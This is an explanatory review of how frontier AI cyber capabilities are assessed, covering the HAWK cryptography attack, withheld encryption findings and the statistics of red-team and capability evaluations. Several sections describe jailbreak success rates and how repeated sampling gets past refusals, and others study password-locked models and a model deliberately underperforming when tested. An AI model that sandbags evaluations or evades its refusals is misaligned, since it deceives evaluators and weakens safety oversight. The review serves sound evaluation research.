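To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index. Scores had risen steadily since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude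 Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of a rise in recorded software vulnerabilities came from the model. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model. If companies suddenly spend far more on searching, they will find more flaws even with an older model.

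Two comparisons with other tools pointed to a smaller gain. The security startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program. The other comparison involved curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

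Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The result may also mean that curl had few flaws left. In that case, even a far better model would have found almost nothing, and the test couldn't have distinguished it from the model tested.

The review supported Anthropic's claim about exploitation but made its claim about discovery much less certain. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Its skill at exploitation helps with this, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false alarms and better judgments could still matter a lot in practice, since people have to check whatever the model reports.

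### The attack on HAWK, July 2026

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a standard from NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic. It worked with one researcher, a theoretical computer scientist who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

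Straznickas and Weis (2026), both Anthropic researchers, published an attack that exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's design to recover secret keys with much less work. *Beyond LWE* (2026) gives an estimate of 2^108 operations for the smaller of the two main versions, down from 2^150, and 2^182 for the larger, down from 2^288. The attack took hours on one server to recover a key from HAWK-256, a weak version that the designers had published as a challenge.

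Anthropic described this as cutting the key strength in half. A fall from 150 to 108 is less than that, but the rougher estimating method that HAWK's designers used gives about 81, which is roughly half. On either estimate, attacking the main versions would still take far too much computation to be practical. The result damaged HAWK's main selling point, its efficiency, because restoring the lost security would mean roughly doubling the size of the keys. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that the designers withdrew HAWK from the NIST process on 29 July, the day after the announcement.

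Anthropic concluded from this attack and the AES result that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. Nobody seriously disputed that the attack works. HAWK's designers helped verify it, and the cryptographer Daniel Apon confirmed it within hours of its release. The later evidence mostly concerned how much of the work Claude had done.

Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry would allow such an attack, but nobody knew of one in HAWK. NIST had also asked researchers to look harder at this part of the design. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final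 step. Green also notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

These comments narrow what the demonstration shows without making it trivial. Experts had missed the step even though they knew where to look, and the person guiding the model was not one of those experts. The result is strong evidence that the model can finish a line of research that humans have laid out, but weaker evidence that it can start a new one.

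Leiden University says that a human reached similar results later the same week. This comparison is useful if that person worked independently, but much less so if they had already seen Anthropic's attack, since prior exposure helps people as well as models.

The researcher Hengyi Luo announced something closer to a replication, a separate attack on HAWK that GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal human guidance. The paper is dated 17 July, before Anthropic published its own. The attack was weaker and used a different method, but it suggests that the ability wasn't limited to one company's model or set-up. Anthropic later found other attacks, including one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer against a weakened version of the LEA cipher, with 13 of its 24 rounds. These make it less likely that the HAWK result was just luck.

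### The withheld cryptography findings, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, don't affect NIST's newer standards for resisting quantum computers and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

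Outsiders therefore can't apply most of the checks above. They don't know how much of the work the models did rather than the researchers, what it cost, or how many other algorithms the companies tried without finding a weakness. The companies didn't say that they had found the same weakness, though the word "separately" suggests replication.

Anthropic had published a different set of cryptographic results five days earlier, so other experts could assess them. One paper gave a faster theoretical attack on lattice problems, the type of mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Cryptographers who had read the work could explain almost at once why it wasn't the disaster that rumours had suggested. Three of them told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack was completely impractical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist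 at MIT, said that it would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) also notes that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a cryptographic system.

Outsiders have to rely on people who have been briefed on the withheld findings. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and "valid" and said that it concerned algorithms now in use. According to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". These statements are good evidence that the weakness exists but much poorer evidence of its size, because neither man said what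 resources an attack would require.

The official warnings are also hard to interpret. The US National Security Agency described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* thinks the two statements concern different questions. Someone can collect encrypted data today and decrypt it years later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may already matter for data that must stay secret for years.

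Companies' actions are another clue. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* explains that experts already expected quantum computers to threaten that type of cryptography. Companies therefore already had a reason to leave it, and the move doesn't show that the weakness is in elliptic curves. The public evidence fits either a modest improvement in one attack or a much larger one that still needs more computing than anyone has today.

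## What repeated trials and clean results show

A model that fails a task once might still succeed on most attempts. Evaluators learn more by repeating the task, because a long run of failures makes a high success rate unlikely. This conclusion applies only to the conditions they tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt at a task with probability p, independently of its other attempts. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

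When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 straight failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication might still cause it in up to 5% of patients.

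The exact version is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of successes and reduces to the formula above when there are none. It gives an upper limit of 0.57% after 520 failures, 14% after 20 and 95% after one. A two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends, gives 0.71% for 520 failures, so evaluators should state which they used. For one success in 20 attempts at the same task, the two-sided interval runs from 0.13% to 25%.

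In the earlier example of 20 hacking tasks, the model failed 19 of them in one attempt each. Its success rate on any one of those 19 could still be as high as 95%. Each failure comes from a different task, so the failures can't be combined to set a limit for any one task. Safety tests often stop almost as early. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples, but three clean samples are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

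The method for calculating a 95% upper limit produces a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below a particular limit. To calculate that probability, evaluators need a prior, which states how likely they thought each rate was before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to assume very little can give conflicting estimates when the event has never occurred. After 520 failures, for example, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. They recommend using any real information available.

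### How far a clean result should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another, which an upper limit doesn't. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests that count harmful outputs. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. Testers try 520 prompts, the number in a public set called AdvBench, and get no harmful output. The chance of this result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio of higher to lower is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at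 44%. If the testers had seen exactly one harmful output, the ratio would be 1.54 and the chance would rise to 61%. One harmful output is stronger evidence than none, but either result only weakly favors one rate over the other.

A clean sheet is much stronger evidence when the suspected rate is higher. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts is about 0.07, so a 50% probability that the model has the higher rate falls to 7%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, and calculates that this clean sheet provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output would. At these rates, a single harmful output also favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five in 520 prompts. With 520 prompts and the higher rate still double the lower one, a clean sheet becomes the stronger evidence when the higher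 rate is above about 0.13%, and a single harmful output stops counting against the model when that rate reaches about 0.27%.

Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds, on a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. A clean result, with no harmful responses, is the strongest evidence of safety that a set of prompts can provide, so it sets the ceiling for such evidence. For n prompts, the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio is roughly −np(1 − r), where p is the higher of the two harm rates being compared and r is the lower rate as a fraction of p. Testers therefore need about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) prompts to reach a chosen likelihood ratio τ. A harm one-tenth as common requires about ten times as many prompts, and rescoring the same results cannot reduce that number.

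These are Kaur's figures for the number of clean, independent prompts needed. The first three rows compare the rate in each column with half that rate.

| What the clean sheet should do | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
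| Have under a 5% chance of occurring at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

How far the odds must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the developer needs to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and none produces the harm, the result can't halve the odds for harms that occur on fewer than about 0.0014% of prompts. Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms.

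Part of the difficulty comes from comparing a rate with half of itself. If the alternative is a model that never produces the harmful output, cutting the odds of a 0.1% rate tenfold takes about 2,300 clean results, instead of the 4,602 needed when the alternative is half that rate. The comparison with zero is often closer to what an evaluator wants to know about a capability.

### Prompts that resemble one another

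The calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but people who build test sets often write many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of variations and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones if they come in families of 10, and about 153 if they come in families of 25. Kaur treats this effective sample size as a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the correlation to calculate the final upper limit.

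Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, though a user normally receives only one answer to a prompt.

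Test prompts may also differ from those the model will get in use. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of the queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from what attackers would write. But without some reason to think the test prompts represent the prompts of interest, no number of clean results can establish an upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

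### From harmful outputs to capability

A count of harmful outputs reflects a model's willingness to answer as well as its ability. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 requests and answers the other one expertly has a low rate of harmful outputs even though it has the ability to produce them. A judge may also mark an answer as harmful when its instructions wouldn't work. The 0.57% upper limit from 520 prompts that produced no harmful outputs applies only to how often the model produces such outputs, and it could be accurate even for an extremely capable model.

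The same mathematics applies to capability if evaluators test a helpful-only version of the model and count verified successes at a task. How much a run of failures shows then depends on how often a capable model would have succeeded in the same test.

Kaur also makes the stronger claim that a null result (a test in which the ability didn't appear) has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the hypothesis that a model can't produce an output "under any elicitation procedure", however many trials the testers run. This is nearly true if a capable model would succeed once in a million attempts and the testers make 520, but Kaur's own calculation for red-team campaigns shows that it isn't true in general.

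In that calculation, a campaign finds the ability in 90% of capable models and wrongly reports it in 10% of incapable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is 3.17 bits of evidence against the ability. This lowers a 50% probability that the model is capable to 10%, and a second independent campaign that also finds nothing lowers it to about 1%. Roughly 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts would provide as much evidence as one such campaign, if the choice were between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt after seeing the last answer.

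The words "any elicitation" do point to a real limit on this evidence. Suppose 20% of capable models would reveal the ability only under a method the testers don't have, while each campaign finds it in 90% of the other capable models and never reports it falsely. If the chance that a model is capable starts at 50%, one failed campaign lowers it to 22%. A thousand failed campaigns of the same kind would lower it only to 17%, because all of them miss the same models. The testers would need a different method to lower it further.

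To find out how often a campaign detects an ability, evaluators need a positive control, a model that they know has the ability. Researchers can make one by planting a hidden ability in a model, and then check whether testers recover it. Similarly, in medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no side effects to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed.

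The detection rate measured on the control also has sampling error. If a campaign detects the ability in 9 of 10 runs on the control, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is only about 61%. At that limit, with the same 10% false-report rate, a failed campaign lowers a 50% probability that the model has the ability to about 30%, rather than the 10% it would reach with a 90% detection rate. The control may also be easier to test than the real model, particularly if the real model notices the test and deliberately does badly.

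A high detection rate isn't enough. If a campaign gives a positive result for 90% of capable models and 85% of incapable ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one in the example above. Kaur accepts that the rate for incapable models is harder to estimate. It should be close to zero for tasks with a clear test of success, such as reading a hidden string.

### A template for reporting null results

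Kaur proposes that developers fill in a form for each model and each type of harm before they use a null result as evidence of safety. It asks for:

- the harm and the threat it represents, the elicitation method, and whether a trial is a prompt or a whole campaign
- the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between similar prompts and the effective sample size
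- the exact upper limit, a second limit adjusted for similar prompts, and the smallest difference that the testers planned to detect, with their chance of detecting it
- the elicitation rates under the two hypotheses, with the positive control used, the resulting likelihood ratio, and the ratio required given the costs of a mistake and the prior odds
- how closely the prompts match those in real use, and whether the results hold for reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks
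- the strongest claim that the numbers support, and whether the harm may be too rare for this kind of test.

Developers already have most of this information. But in nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm-rate result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, and none that gave the correlation. For a capability test, the form would also need to include the test conditions, such as the tools and the computing budget.

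### Success within k attempts

Attackers can often retry, so evaluators also measure the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k. For a single task with success probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a set of tasks, it is the average of the tasks' pass@k values.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for estimating pass@k without bias from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes b attempts and succeeds s times, the estimate is 1 − C(b − s, k)/C(b, k), where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from b. This is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is about 45%. The formula can't estimate pass@k for k larger than b.

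After n failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on an attacker's chance of success in k attempts of the same kind. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the testers did, the limit is 95%, so the clean result gives hardly any reassurance. The limit falls to 26% if the testers made ten times as many attempts as the attacker will, and to 3% if they made about 100 times as many.

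Rare failures to refuse also matter when an attacker can retry. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request. A safety ranking of models can therefore depend on how many tries testers assume an attacker will get.

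A few samples are usually enough to show a model's typical behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict on 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers agreed for 95%. But if a model gives one harmful answer in 20, the majority verdict is "safe", even though an attacker with 20 tries has a good chance of getting a harmful answer.

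### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Researchers use these rates to rank models and jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

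The first condition fails when one attack gets more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an experiment in which a jailbreak that varied a model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, while one that added an optimised string of text had a success rate of 31%. The first jailbreak was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

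Chouldechova and colleagues then asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times, with very random sampling and no jailbreak. It complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least do better than repeating the request without one.

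The second condition can fail because the requests aren't harmful. One of the 160 requests asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. The researchers thought that only one of the ten requests in the political activity category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

Judges' mistakes can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time against each of two models, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the real successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each jailbreak.

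Repeated sampling greatly magnifies such errors. If a judge flags one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, and a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to each request, about 63% of the requests will appear to have produced a harmful answer. Results like those for Llama-3.1-8B therefore depend on the judge almost never flagging a harmless answer, or on people checking the answers it flags.

Even a fair comparison needs a large sample. By Kaur's calculation, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1%. These requirements don't apply to a red team that only wants to find examples of what can go wrong.

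### Forecasting from small samples

Testers usually can't make as many attempts as all of a model's users together, so researchers try to predict the results of many attempts from a few. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems a model solves often rises along a smooth curve as it gets more attempts, although some combinations of model and task didn't fit the pattern. For a single problem, the chance of never succeeding shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over many problems improves more slowly because some are extremely hard.

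A small sample can easily miss those hard problems. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the problems and a 0.1% chance on the rest. It solves 52% of them within 50 attempts and 55% within 100, so the share it solves appears to have almost stopped rising, but it solves 82% within 1,000 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how the success probabilities vary across problems, rather than extending the curve. They assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and fit it to the numbers of successes and attempts. They also devote more of the attempts to problems the model has rarely solved. They tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. It was more accurate than earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success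 rates above 100%.

This method can't identify a real limit on ability because it assumes the model has some chance of solving every problem. Its forecast approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if the model could never solve some of the problems. The method also assumes that each attempt starts afresh. Kazdan and colleagues exclude models that learn from earlier errors and attackers who adjust their prompts, so their forecast could be too low for an agent that debugs its own code.

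*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how bad the worst of many queries will be. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour in one sample. A query may look harmless because this chance is tiny, but the chances add up across many queries. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

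Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that these scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line and extend it to a larger number of queries. For example, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries asking for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances.

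These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the two accuracy figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because many of the probabilities were very small. Jones and colleagues got better results in a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error there was a factor of about 1.5, and their predictions of when some query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

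Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests and assumed that future queries would come from the same source. Attackers who change their approach break this assumption. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts mostly concern models that refuse harmful requests, so they are better evidence about when refusals will fail than about what the models know.

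Forecasters must start from good estimates of small probabilities, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests combining such estimates with the method of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues get these estimates by altering a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then giving each answer less weight if the original model was less likely to produce it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, each instance of that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

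*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs using only the model's answers. Its method finds the prompts with the most extreme results, searches near them for more extreme ones, and multiplies the proportions that pass each stage. If 10% pass at each of four stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000. The paper used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long outputs. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often this happens in real use. The method also needs a score that ranks answers by how close they are to the target, which a hacking task scored only as pass or fail doesn't provide.

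## Experiments on how much ability a test misses

To learn what a model could do under other conditions, testers have to change the conditions and measure how much the score changes. Repeating the same test doesn't show this. The elicitation gap is researchers' term for the difference between what a test brought out and what a better effort could bring out.

### Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests for language models that Meta published in April 2024. One group of tests uses short C programs, generated at random so that no model could have memorised them. Each program has a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. The model has to write an input that spills over and sets a particular variable to the right value. It gets half marks if the overflow reaches the variable but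 sets it wrongly. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5%, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models weren't yet proficient at writing exploits.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, argued that the test was unrealistically hard. The model saw the program once and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning or testing the string first. Human security researchers work by guessing, testing and correcting, so Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let models do the same. It gave them a tool for browsing code, a place to run Python scripts, a debugger and an automatic check for success, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also reran Meta's original prompt for comparison. The table shows average scores, using the best of 20 attempts for models that had 20.

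| Model | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |

More tries with the original prompt wouldn't have closed this gap. Every success in those reruns earned only half marks, so GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% because it reached the variable in about 40% of the programs but never set it correctly. Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at around 50%. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo got full marks on every program within ten tries.

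The scaffold helped the two weaker models much less, because they struggled to use several tools in a row. But part of Gemini 1.5 Flash's trouble came from the prompt. Neither Meta's prompt nor the first version of Naptime's mentioned that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Flash's score over 20 tries rose from 26% to as much as 72%. A tester who had stopped at the first version might reasonably have decided that Flash was too weak for the task.

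Glazunov and Brand's results on a second group of tests, in which the model must crash a program, show that a jump in score can have other causes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% with the original set-up and 76% with 20 Naptime tries. Many of the programs had an unintended easy solution, and removing it cut the 76% to 55%. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that makes memory errors show up more reliably as crashes, so that successes were less likely to go uncounted. On the corrected programs, with one try each, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12% in the original set-up, 26% with better crash detection and 32% with Naptime. Better crash detection therefore accounted for 14 of the 20 percentage points gained.

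Glazunov and Brand were cautious about what these results meant for real security work. Every test contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it the same way, whereas much of a researcher's job is working out where to look. But their team kept developing the system, and Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that a later version built around Gemini 1.5 Pro found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 1% on the buffer-overflow tests with Meta's prompt.

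### How large the gap usually is

Naptime is one striking case and may not be typical. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the typical improvement. They surveyed post-training enhancements, which are ways of improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it to think step by step, or generating many answers and choosing the best.

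A gain of ten points on a mathematics test isn't comparable with a gain of ten points on a reading test, but both can be converted into the extra training that would produce the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well with an enhancement as a plain model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so its compute-equivalent gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

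Most enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some methods made each answer 100 times as expensive to produce. The plain model that a developer tests may therefore be far weaker than what a user with modest resources could build from it.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to a new model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They drew on papers that introduced successful techniques, and researchers rarely write papers about techniques that had no effect. The gains are also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain factor of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but no gain on many other language tests. Nobody knew how far the gains from several enhancements would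 add up, or whether they would grow or shrink as models got larger.

Developers have since built many of these enhancements into their models, which now reason at length and use tools by default. The evidence is mixed on whether this has closed much of the gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

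*The Capability Frontier* (2026) compares 21 language models on 16 sets of tests. It estimates that someone who always picked the best model for each question would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing several runs of each model raises the improvement to 82%. These figures assume that the user always knows which model and which answer to pick. An attacker who wants a working exploit comes close to that, because they can run each candidate and keep the one that works. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory can't check it nearly as easily, so for them the improvement is smaller than 82%.

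Many of the failures that make tests underestimate a model may have little to do with its skill. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that agents can fail because of a CAPTCHA, a refusal or a broken server. An evaluator can fix such problems by hand on a few long tasks, but not on hundreds. The paper recommends small, closely supervised tests for finding the best a model can do, and large samples for measuring its average performance. It also notes that test scores may overstate a model's ability, because developers can train on any task that can be specified precisely enough for a test.

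### Hiding an ability and looking for it

Researchers found each of these gaps by closing part of it, and nobody knows how much remained. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 100% is an exception, but only because the test had a maximum score. A model may also underperform on purpose. Positive controls avoid this uncertainty because researchers know in advance what those models can do.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Testers who don't have the password then try to get the same performance, and the natural measure of their success is the share of the gap they recover:

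(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score).

If a model scores 25% without the password and 65% with it, and testers reach 61% without it, they have recovered 36 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 90%.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. When they fine-tuned on correct answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, and 512 examples were little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on one kind of locked problem also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. Examples from an unrelated area that they had not locked did little.

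The failures matter more for dangerous capabilities. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well short of its real ability, no matter how many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model, and that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

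Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's own successes. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds during training. In programming, it recovered most of the hidden ability when the locked model's visible answers were sometimes right. It did poorly in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem, and it failed completely when the locked model produced random text.

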